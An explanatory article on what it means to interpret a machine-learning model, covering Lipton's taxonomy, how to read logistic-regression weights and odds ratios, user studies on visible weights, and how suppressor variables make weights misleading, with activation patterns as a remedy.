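# What counts as interpretability of a learned model: weights, embedding plots and input-output relations

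## What does it mean to interpret a learned model?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a trained model. It became more important as these models entered medicine, criminal justice and finance, where people often want to know the reasons for a decision. Some people call a model interpretable when they can read its numbers, others when they can draw a picture of what it has learned, and others when they can grasp how its outputs depend on its inputs. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, so two people applying different standards can disagree about whether it is interpretable and both be right.

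A learned model is a rule with adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. A person chooses the rule's form, and a training algorithm sets the numbers to fit examples. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write the model as f_θ(x), where x is the input, θ the numbers and f the form. After training, θ is fixed, so the model is an ordinary mathematical function. Newton's law of gravitation is also a model by this definition, and Gambhir and colleagues hold that it differs from a neural network only in size.

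### One task and three things to understand

For example, a model can be trained to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The input is the text of a review, the output is the verdict, and the training examples are reviews that people have already labelled. The model computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted into features, which are measured properties of the input, such as how often a word occurs or how long the review is.

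In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) apply a logistic regression with six features to a sample film review. The reviewer calls the film hokey and its writing second-rate, but praises the cast and music and admits to enjoying the whole thing. The model multiplies each feature by its own weight, a number set in training, then adds the products and a constant.

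| Feature | Value in this review | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of words on a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Count of words on a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| "No" occurs (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Count of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| An exclamation mark occurs (1 or 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
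| Constant | | | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.83** |

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns the sum z into a probability. Here the probability is 0.70, which is above one half, so the model classifies the review as "favourable". Jurafsky and Martin assumed these weights for the example; in a real model, they would be learned in training. A simpler version replaces the hand-made features with counts of how often each word in the vocabulary occurs, and gives each word its own weight. "Awesome" would probably get a large positive weight and "abysmal" a large negative one. These weights are one thing a person might understand about a film-review model.

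Another thing to interpret is how a model represents words, and for this the example needs a neural network. *Neural Networks*, a chapter by Jurafsky and Martin, defines this as a network of small computing units, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out a single number. One can picture it as stacked logistic regressions, where the outputs of the lower ones serve as features for the upper ones and nobody chooses those features by hand. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model learns for a word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so a classifier that uses embeddings can handle a word missing from its labelled reviews if those reviews contained other words of similar meaning.

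A list of 200 numbers is hard to interpret by eye, so researchers usually reduce each word's vector to two numbers and plot the words as points, often with t-SNE, which tends to put similar vectors close together. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) includes such a plot of the region around "sweet", where the neighbours include "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate". For *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), Li, Chen and colleagues trained networks on sentences and phrases from film reviews with sentiment labels, using vectors of 60 numbers, and plotted single words together with short phrases. "Not good" landed among the negative words, and "not bad" also landed nearer the negative words than the positive ones. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned something subtler than reversing the sentiment at every "not", since linguists had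 long described the same asymmetry in human language.

One can also try to understand the relation between review and verdict, whatever weights or vectors produce it. A hand-written rule shows what understanding this relation completely would be like. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a rule that marks a review as positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. Anyone who reads the rule knows which reviews it will mark as positive, including reviews that nobody has written yet. They can also see that it's a poor rule, because it would mark "I would love my money back" as positive. For a learned model, the equivalent would be an account, short enough to keep in mind, of how the verdict changes as words are added, removed or combined.

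### Lipton's taxonomy

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observed that many papers claimed their models were interpretable but few defined the word. Lipton argued that either researchers agreed on a definition no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and their claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined and covered several separate ideas.

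*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% contained a formal definition of what their explanations were meant to achieve. The figure is rough because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of the 25 they checked by hand. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion that few papers include such a definition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, and *GFGE* (2026) offers five related definitions.

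Lipton responded by sorting the existing ideas into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc explanation covers what else one can learn from a trained model, usually without showing how it works.

Transparency comes in three forms. The strictest is simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The six-feature model passes easily, as the table shows. The version with a weight for every word is harder to judge, because a vocabulary often has between 10,000 and 50,000 words. Lipton points out that a large model may need little calculation for a single prediction. His example is the decision tree, which sorts an input by a series of questions, so a prediction follows only one path through what may be an enormous tree. Similarly, the word-by-word regression has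 enough weights to fill a book, but the sample review has only 66 words and punctuation marks. Its prediction uses at most 66 weights and the constant, which takes a few minutes with a pocket calculator. Whether that model counts as simulatable depends on whether one considers its size or the work behind one prediction, and on what one thinks is a reasonable time.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, number and calculation must have an intuitive meaning, even if there are far too many to take in at once. The weight on "awesome" meets that condition. Lipton notes that requiring meaningful inputs rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Text models can have such features too. Jurafsky and Martin describe software that creates a feature for every pair of neighbouring words and identifies each by an integer. Without a record of which pair each integer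 stands for, a reader can't interpret a large weight on feature number 48,211.

Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted features, leads to a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks, which have many layers of units. Someone can understand the training procedure in this way and still know nothing about the particular weights it produces.

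Lipton's category of post-hoc explanation includes explanations in words, visualizations such as t-SNE plots, comparisons with similar examples, and accounts of single predictions. He adds that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this post-hoc sense, because how people decide may have little to do with how they later explain their decisions. In a revised version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* for *Communications of the ACM*, Lipton complains that discussions of visualization focus on form and appeal and still lack a rigorous standard of correctness. By contrast, readers can check any line of the table above by redoing the multiplication.

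So the weights of a logistic regression fall under decomposability, and under simulatability too if there are few enough of them, while the plot of word vectors is a post-hoc visualization. Lipton has no separate category for understanding the relation between review and verdict. Simulatability comes closest, but someone who can compute the verdict on any one review by hand may still not know what the reviews judged favourable have in common. Lipton mentions the relation only in passing, when he remarks that the full mapping a neural network has learned may be hard to describe briefly. Philosophers have since called this kind of understanding functional interpretability.

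Lipton also used the taxonomy to argue against the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He granted that linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But deep networks can be more decomposable, because they tend to use raw or lightly processed inputs, such as the words themselves, while a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made features to predict as well. He advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense.

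### The model and the world, the whole and the single case

Two further distinctions cut across Lipton's groups. The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, separates understanding of a model, where the model itself is the object of study, from understanding with a model, where it is an instrument for learning about whatever the data came from. For example, a researcher might ask why a classifier called a film review favourable, which is a question about the classifier. A researcher might also ask whether negative reviews are more likely to discuss the cinematography, which is a question about reviewers. Jurafsky and Martin mention the second as the sort of hypothesis that researchers test with logistic regression. To answer it, researchers have to control for the film's genre, its year of release and perhaps the length of the review, because any of these might produce the same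 pattern. The weight on "cinematography" is a fact about the classifier whether or not they control for these variables.

Räz uses the distinction to answer one of Lipton's objections to linear models, that their weights can shift when the analyst adds or drops a feature. He accepts that the problem is real but argues that it concerns the relation between the model and the world, and that one can still understand the function itself. That seems right, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted to use the weights to learn about reviewers.

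Researchers use "explanation" and related terms in different ways. Gambhir and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for the link between the model and what scientists already know about its subject. By their definition, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether its gravitational constant is right or wrong. Lipton uses "explanation" to mean an account that someone produces after training and that may have no bearing on the world.

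The other distinction is between global and local understanding. Global understanding covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, while local understanding covers one prediction or a small neighbourhood around it. In the table, the column of products is local because it describes a single review, in which the two negative words took ten points off the sum. The column of weights is global because the same six numbers apply to every review. In a logistic regression, anyone with the weights can work out the products for any review. A deep network lacks this direct link between global and local understanding. Lipton's example is the saliency map, an image that marks which parts of an input would most affect the output if they changed slightly. He warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map, so a correct explanation of one prediction can be misleading when applied to the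 next.

### What people want it for

Which of these senses matters depends on the person's goal. Lipton observed that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. He found five such concerns in the literature, namely trust, causality, transfer to new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project, and let them pick several answers. Twenty chose understanding patterns in data, twenty chose trust, eighteen chose debugging a model, and three chose complying with regulations. The sample is small, and people who had found the methods useful may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the survey shows that people use the same family of tools both to learn about the world and to repair models.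 *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) recommends that researchers begin by naming the problem they want to solve and the audience they want to inform.

Trust is the hardest to define of Lipton's five goals for interpretability. If trusting a model that classifies reviews only means being confident that it is usually right, then measuring its accuracy on new reviews is enough, and interpretation adds nothing. But if trust means knowing which reviews the model gets wrong, and whether a person would have got them right, a single accuracy figure doesn't show that.

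Causal questions are about the world, but a model trained to predict learns associations, so examining it can at best suggest hypotheses to test by experiment. Judging whether a model will work in a new setting requires knowledge of both the model and the world. Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This pattern was correct in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and the pattern would no longer have held. To foresee this, someone would have to know how asthma affected the model's predictions and how hospitals treated patients who had it.

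An interpretation meant to inform a human decision-maker may not need to explain how the model works internally. For example, Lipton suggests that a doctor could benefit from seeing similar past cases alongside a model's diagnosis.

A question about fairness may not require looking inside the model either. Jurafsky and Martin describe a test in which Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave 200 sentiment-analysis systems pairs of sentences that differed only in a first name. One name was common among African Americans and the other among European Americans. Most of the systems scored the sentence with the African American name as less positive. This finding is about the relation between input and output, but it covers only a small part of that relation, because swapping names doesn't show how the systems treat a reviewer who writes in dialect.

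## What can be read off the weights of a logistic regression?

The sum that a logistic regression computes from its weighted features is on a scale called log-odds. For a review with features x₁ to xₙ,

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where b is the constant and each w is the weight on one feature. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.4. A sum of weighted features can come out at any number, positive or negative, and so can log-odds, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The model therefore does its adding in log-odds and converts the result at the end with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

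Suppose a model of film reviews uses the counts of three words as its features. Its constant is −0.2, and its weights are +1.6 for "excellent", −1.1 for "dull" and −0.4 for "not".

| Words in the review | Sum | Log-odds | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| "excellent" | −0.2 + 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| "dull" | −0.2 − 1.1 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| "not dull" | −0.2 − 0.4 − 1.1 | −1.7 | 0.15 |

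The model misclassifies "not dull", which most readers would take as mild praise. The error is easy to explain. "Not" and "dull" both have negative weights, and the model can only add them, so one word can't reverse the effect of another. Someone with only the weights could predict that "not dull" would score lower than "dull" without running the model.

### Odds ratios and probabilities

Medical researchers often report e^w instead of the weight w. This number is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the feature goes up by one unit and the other features stay the same. For "excellent" it is e^1.6, or 4.95. A review with none of the three words has odds of 0.82 of being favourable, and adding "excellent" multiplies those odds by 4.95, to 4.06. A negative weight gives a factor below 1. The odds ratio for "dull" is 0.33, so the word cuts the odds to a third.

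This factor is the same for every review, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. In a review with none of the three words, the probability is 0.45. Adding "excellent" once raises it to 0.80, a second time to 0.95 and a third time to 0.99, although each addition raises the log-odds by the same 1.6. For a small change in a feature, the probability changes by about w × p(1 − p) per unit, where w is the feature's weight and p is the current probability. This rate is largest at p = 0.5, where it is a quarter of the weight, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

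When a decision depends on a threshold, the same change in a feature can alter the decision for one person and not for another. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical model that predicts the risk of a bad outcome, such as a loan default, and labels anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. One feature has a weight of 1.61, which gives an odds ratio of about 5. Alice starts at a risk of 0.10 and Bob at 0.25, and the feature rises by one unit for both. Alice's risk rises to 0.357 and Bob's to 0.625, so only Bob becomes high-risk. To predict this from the weight, each would also need to know their own starting risk, which depends on all their other features, then convert it to odds, multiply by five and convert the result back to a probability.

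An odds ratio is also easily mistaken for a ratio of probabilities. Srimaneekarn, Hayter and colleagues (2022) make this mistake in *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry*, a tutorial for dental researchers. In one example, a model of who has a high level of a mouth microbe, people with secondary education have an odds ratio of 5.26 compared with people who had at most primary education. The paper describes this as a risk 5.26 times as high. If 30% of the less educated group had a high level, a risk 5.26 times as high would be 158%, which is impossible. An odds ratio of 5.26 would give 69%. The two readings are close only when the event is rare. From a starting risk of 1%, both give about 5%.

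### Why people treat the weights as an interpretation

Räz lists the properties that make linear models easy to understand. Each feature has a single weight, which directly shows how strongly the feature counts in the output. The contributions add up, so a person can study each feature separately and combine the results. The same change in a feature also makes the same difference everywhere, which is true only of linear functions, so what someone learns about the model at one point holds at every other. Räz adds that the graph of a linear model is a flat surface, which one can draw when there are one or two features.

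Räz discusses models that predict a quantity, such as a price. In a logistic regression, these properties hold for the log-odds and only partly for the probability. An effect has the same direction on both because the logistic function always rises, so a word with a positive weight raises the probability of "favourable" in every possible review. The size of its effect on the probability can vary, though, as the repeated "excellent" shows.

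Even so, someone who knows only that "excellent" has a weight of 1.6 knows how adding the word changes the odds for any review. Räz observes that the weights of a linear model translate directly into the behaviour of the predictor function, the mapping from inputs to outputs. Reading the weights is generally different from understanding the relation between review and verdict, but in a small linear model, a person who has read the weights can understand most of that relation.

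### Units, standardization and sparsity

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts linear models as decomposable because the sign and magnitude of a weight "directly indicate contribution". This is true of the sign, but the magnitude also depends on the feature's units.

Another model in the dentistry tutorial predicts whether a patient has high blood sugar. Its weights are 0.961 for a body mass index above 23, 0.558 for a family history of diabetes, 0.371 for age and 0.250 for the condition of the gums. The apparent importance of age depends on its unit, which here is ten years. With age in single years, its weight would be 0.037 and it would rank last instead of third, while in units of thirty years its weight would be 1.113 and it would rank first. The predictions would be identical in all three versions, because the value of the feature shrinks as the weight grows.

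The usual remedy is to standardize each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Each weight then gives the change in log-odds for an increase of one standard deviation in that feature, which puts age and body mass on a common scale.

Standardized weights, though, measure how much the ordinary variation of a feature in this dataset moves the output. A word that occurs once in 1% of reviews, and never in the rest, has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If "excellent" were that rare, its weight of 1.6 would become 0.16 after standardization, and it would rank below many common words that matter much less when they occur. The original weight is therefore better for explaining why the model gave one particular review a high score. Standardized weights also change with the sample. The same effect of age would get a larger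 weight in a clinic that sees children and pensioners than in one that sees only students.

A model with a weight for each of 10,000 words is also hard to interpret because nobody can keep so many numbers in mind. The training method lasso helps by setting many of the weights to exactly zero. Ordinary training chooses weights to minimise the error on the training examples, while lasso minimises that error plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), where the analyst chooses the number λ.

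This produces zeros because moving a weight away from zero by a small amount d adds λd to the penalty, so the weight moves only if that reduces the error by more than λd. If a word barely helps, the reduction is smaller than λd and its weight stays at zero. Another common penalty uses the squares of the weights. With that penalty, the same move adds only λd², which for small d is tiny compared with even a modest reduction in error, so nearly every weight ends up small but not zero.

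Lasso's penalty also depends on units. For the same effect on the prediction, the weight on age in years is a tenth of the weight on age in decades, so its penalty is a tenth as large. Analysts therefore usually standardize the features before applying lasso.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls a model sparse if few of its parameters are nonzero and parsimonious if it uses few features. The two are equivalent in a linear model with one weight per feature. According to Leblanc, both make it easier to understand what each part of a model does.

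A model can be made sparse without losing much accuracy. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) compared an ordinary logistic regression, a lasso model and a scoring system with a few small whole-number weights. All three performed about equally well on test data, although their weights differed greatly. The paper concludes that the model that is easier to read and use is then preferable, which is reasonable advice for a clinic. But if very different sets of weights predict equally well, a reader can't treat any one of them as the pattern in the data. A zero from lasso doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, because when two words nearly always occur together, lasso may keep one and drop the other.

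Different datasets can also lead to the same weights. Leblanc's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look nothing alike when plotted but have almost the same regression line. The slope and constant of that line describe the fitted model completely, but they don't show whether a straight line was a sensible description of the data.

### When there are hundreds of weights

Sparsity helps less when the information is spread thinly over many features. For example, a linear classifier that recognises handwritten digits in grey images of 784 pixels has one weight per pixel for each digit. Suppose that the weight of one pixel near the left edge is −0.02 for the digit 3. Brightening that pixel by one unit then lowers the score for 3 by 0.02. This meaning is exact but probably of no use to a reader, because a single pixel means nothing to them. Leblanc doesn't count pixels as features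 at all, because he reserves the word for meaningful inputs.

The weights are easier to understand when arranged in the same grid as the image and coloured by sign. In the set for 0, the positive weights form a rough ring around an empty centre. In the set for 3, they roughly trace the curves of a 3. A viewer can see that ink counts in favour of a digit where that digit usually has ink. However, the viewer is now looking at a picture rather than reading weights, and the picture gives a general impression without the means to work out an output. It would be hard to tell from the picture whether the classifier still recognises a 3 that sits slightly too far to the left.

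The picture also works only because pixels have a natural arrangement. Words have no such arrangement, so people usually sort a text model's weights and read the most positive and most negative. This leaves out thousands of words with weights near zero, which together can affect a prediction more than the few words at the extremes.

Räz accepts that a person who fully understands how linear models work may still lose their overall grasp of one that has too many inputs. But he argues that the same is true of every kind of model, so it is no special objection to linear ones. He treats interpretability as a matter of degree, which fits the digit classifier well. Its form is as simple as the three-word model's, but a person understands much less of what it does.

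### What people do with visible weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on how much a list of weights helps people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the aid of a linear regression. This model is easier to read than a logistic regression because its weights are in dollars and its output is the sum of the weighted inputs.

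One version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other kept those weights and used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. All participants judged the same apartments and received the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

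In the first experiment, each group had about 250 people, and another group of that size worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

Seeing the weights helped people simulate the model only when there were few weights. People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw eight did worse than the groups that saw none.

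Seeing the weights didn't lead people to follow the model more closely. On typical apartments, participants who saw the weights of a two-weight model strayed from its predictions about as far as participants who used an eight-weight model with its weights hidden. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions unchanged.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Surprisingly, participants who could see this weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than participants who couldn't. The later experiments varied the conditions to find out why.

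| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of visible weights on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

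Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. This fits the third experiment, where participants had to look at every apartment before they saw any weights, and the fourth, where the warning pointed them to the odd layout. People who could guess the model's excessive price may also have stuck close to that number after entering it themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the harm still appeared in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask anyone to guess the prediction.

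In a pilot study, participants who saw the two-feature model with its weights began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot from the weights and were using them. This is useful for typical apartments but harmful for one with three bathrooms and a single bedroom.

More recent studies have used additive models, which replace each product of weight and feature with a curve. The model still sums the contributions, but the reader looks at a plot for each feature instead of a single number. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Among the 180 who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the plots chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't. The plots didn't significantly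 improve the accuracy of people's predictions either. These results agree with the earlier finding that transparency does little to make people follow a model. But the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would need well over a thousand participants to detect an effect as small as the one they observed. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much clearer effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

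A pilot study with 42 participants is more encouraging about how people handle a model's mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an additive model on too little data, so that it predicted, for example, more bike rentals in strong wind. Participants saw the model's plots and practised on sixteen cases with feedback. In the test afterwards, their average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. However, every participant saw the plots, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the feedback or of already knowing that strong wind discourages cycling.

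How a model is presented also affects how people use it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented the same model either as a score with weights or as a set of logical rules joined by "and" and "or". People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number weights with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Whole-number weights are considered an advantage of scoring systems because they are easy to use, but this result suggests that the ease can make people less careful.

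Few of these experiments required participants to work with log-odds. Dervovic and colleagues tested this with 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase. Each participant saw the weights of a small logistic regression and an example of its output, then had to say how the output would change if one feature changed. They did well at predicting the direction of the change, but when asked for its size, they most often answered "don't know", and only a few answers were correct.

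Participants did far better with a simplified version of the same model. It replaces the S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, so that a weight of 1.61 becomes a change of 0.31 in probability for everyone. The drawback is that any risk below 7% becomes 0 and any risk above 93% becomes 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to logistic regression, because the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of model they were seeing, and someone who knows the formula and has a calculator can get the exact answer. Still, the participants work with such models, and they could not see the size of an effect in the weights.

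With text, people seem to learn the effects of individual words without learning how those effects add up to a prediction. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression to separate fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. During practice, some participants saw words highlighted according to their weights. When the highlights were removed, these participants guessed the model's prediction correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had never seen them, and both figures are barely above the 50% expected from chance.

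Participants also had to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence in its verdict. Those who could see the weights as highlights reversed the verdict in 36.7% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the group without highlights. After the highlights were removed, the rates were 16.0% and 15.0%, although people who had practised with highlights still lowered the model's confidence somewhat more.

A weight can also be clear and still puzzle the person reading it. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regressions on Amazon product reviews and found a positive weight on "problems". In reviews of car products, they found a negative weight on "fit". Both patterns also held in reviews the models had not seen. Buyers expect a car part to fit, so they tend to mention it only when it doesn't. In an experiment with 300 people, participants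 could tell whether a word counted as positive or negative from a chart of how often it occurred in positive and negative reviews, but they didn't find the chart helpful or trustworthy. They needed to see the word in actual reviews and common phrases to explain why it counted that way.

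## When do readable weights mislead?

The positive weight on "problems" reflects a real pattern in the reviews, though it is puzzling. A feature can also get a large weight when it has no relation to the target (the value to be predicted). Some weights change size or even sign when the analyst adds another feature. A reader can't detect any of this from the weights alone, and it happens even in models that predict as well as possible.

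### Features that cancel noise

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The target is Y, and the two features are X₂, which is unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. Since X₁ + X₂ = Y, the best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1 and makes no errors. Anyone who ranked the features by weight would conclude that X₂ is as informative about Y as X₁ is.

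Suppose that Y is either 1 or −1, that X₂ is either 0 or 3, and that the four combinations are equally common.

| Y | X₂ | X₁ = Y − X₂ | X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

Someone who knows only X₂ can only guess Y, because 0 and 3 each occur equally often with both values of Y. Someone who knows only X₁ and applies a single cut-off can get three of the four cases right. Someone who knows both features can get all four right, because they can use X₂ to work out how much to add back to X₁.

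Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that published definitions of the term partly contradict each other. Here it means a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. X₂ can do this because it is unrelated to Y only when one ignores X₁. Among cases with the same X₁, a higher X₂ always goes with a higher Y.

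Haufe and colleagues also describe how a suppressor could arise in medicine. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. Whether a reading is high then depends on the patient's age, so the model has to adjust for it. If normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and each point above normal adds 0.1 to the log-odds of disease, the model computes 0.1 × (pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age) plus a constant. This gives blood pressure a weight of 0.1 and age a weight of −0.05.

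The negative weight on age means that if two people both have a pressure reading of 150, the older one is at lower risk. Normal pressure is 135 at the age of 70 and 115 at the age of 30, so 150 is much closer to normal for the older person. A reader might wrongly conclude from the weight that growing older protects against the disease, although old and young people get it equally often.

### How large a suppressor's weight can be

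In these examples the second feature accounts for the noise exactly. A more realistic problem, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse in detail, has noise that the second feature only partly predicts. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The target Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

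X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only X₁ contains any trace of the target. But because the two kinds of noise are correlated, X₂ helps to estimate the noise in X₁, and the best estimate is (c s₁/s₂)X₂. Subtracting it from X₁ leaves

X₁ − (c s₁/s₂)X₂

so the best weights are proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂).

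The textbook formula gives the same answer. When two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature values in each class. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the weights are proportional to the first column of Σ⁻¹, which is proportional to (s₂², −c s₁s₂). Dividing by s₂² gives (1, −c s₁/s₂).

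With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the ratio c s₁/s₂ is 1.01. The weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are about 0.70 and −0.71, and the feature unrelated to the target has the weight that is larger in magnitude. A logistic regression with plenty of training data would learn weights in the same ratio, about 6.9 and −7.0, because the log-odds in this problem are exactly a weighted sum of the two features.

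The model puts weight on X₂ because doing so improves its predictions. Using X₂ to subtract estimated noise from X₁ reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises the share of correct predictions from 87% to 97%. A model that ignored X₂ would be easier to interpret but would make about four times as many mistakes.

Standardizing the features doesn't solve the problem. The weights become about 9.3 and −5.0, so X₂ still appears more than half as important as X₁. Lasso doesn't reliably fix it either, because it removes features that barely help, and X₂ helps a lot. The suppressor gets little weight when the noise is only weakly correlated. With c = 0.1 and the same variances, its weight would be about an eighth of the weight on X₁.

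Misleading weights are a particular concern for brain researchers, who often train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and then treat the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one sensor that picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the two weights are equally large. In another example, a sensor with no information about the task gets twice the weight of the sensor that has it. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could remove the wrong tissue. Several popular methods for explaining a model after training have the same problem.

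### The activation pattern

The 2013 paper also proposes a repair, which is to convert the weights into an "activation pattern". The weights show how to combine the features into the output, whereas the activation pattern shows how much each feature rises and falls with the output. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the output. The whole pattern is Cov(x)w, where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the features and w is the list of weights.

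When X₁ = Y − X₂, the model's output is Y itself. The entry for X₂ is therefore the covariance of X₂ and Y, which is zero because they are independent. For the problem with partly predictable noise, the covariance matrix is

| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | 1 + s₁² | c s₁s₂ |
| **X₂** | c s₁s₂ | s₂² |

Multiplying the second row by the weights (1, −c s₁/s₂) gives c s₁s₂ − s₂² × c s₁/s₂ = c s₁s₂ − c s₁s₂ = 0. The first row gives 1 + s₁²(1 − c²), or about 1.29 with the numbers above. The pattern is therefore proportional to (1, 0), with a zero for the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues print a smaller first entry because their formula uses only the covariance of the noise, but their second entry is also zero.

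A classifier computes an output from the features. To derive the pattern, Haufe and colleagues instead describe the features as multiples of the output plus noise. They prove in their 2013 paper that only one set of multiples, the pattern, leaves noise that is uncorrelated with the output. For a model with a single output, the pattern is proportional to Cov(x)w. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is also proportional to the weights, so a reader can use the weights directly. Brain recordings almost never meet this condition, and neither do the words in a review.

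To test the method, the researchers simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors in a grid. The signal appeared in two corners of the grid, and a much stronger distracting signal overlapped it in one of them. They trained logistic regressions and compared the results with the true map of the signal.

| Logistic regression | Correlation of its weights with the true map |
|---|---|
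| No penalty | 0.44 |
| Lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Squared penalty | 0.76 |

The activation patterns of the same models had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. All three sets of weights also had large values in a corner that contained only the distracting signal. These values were stable across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test.

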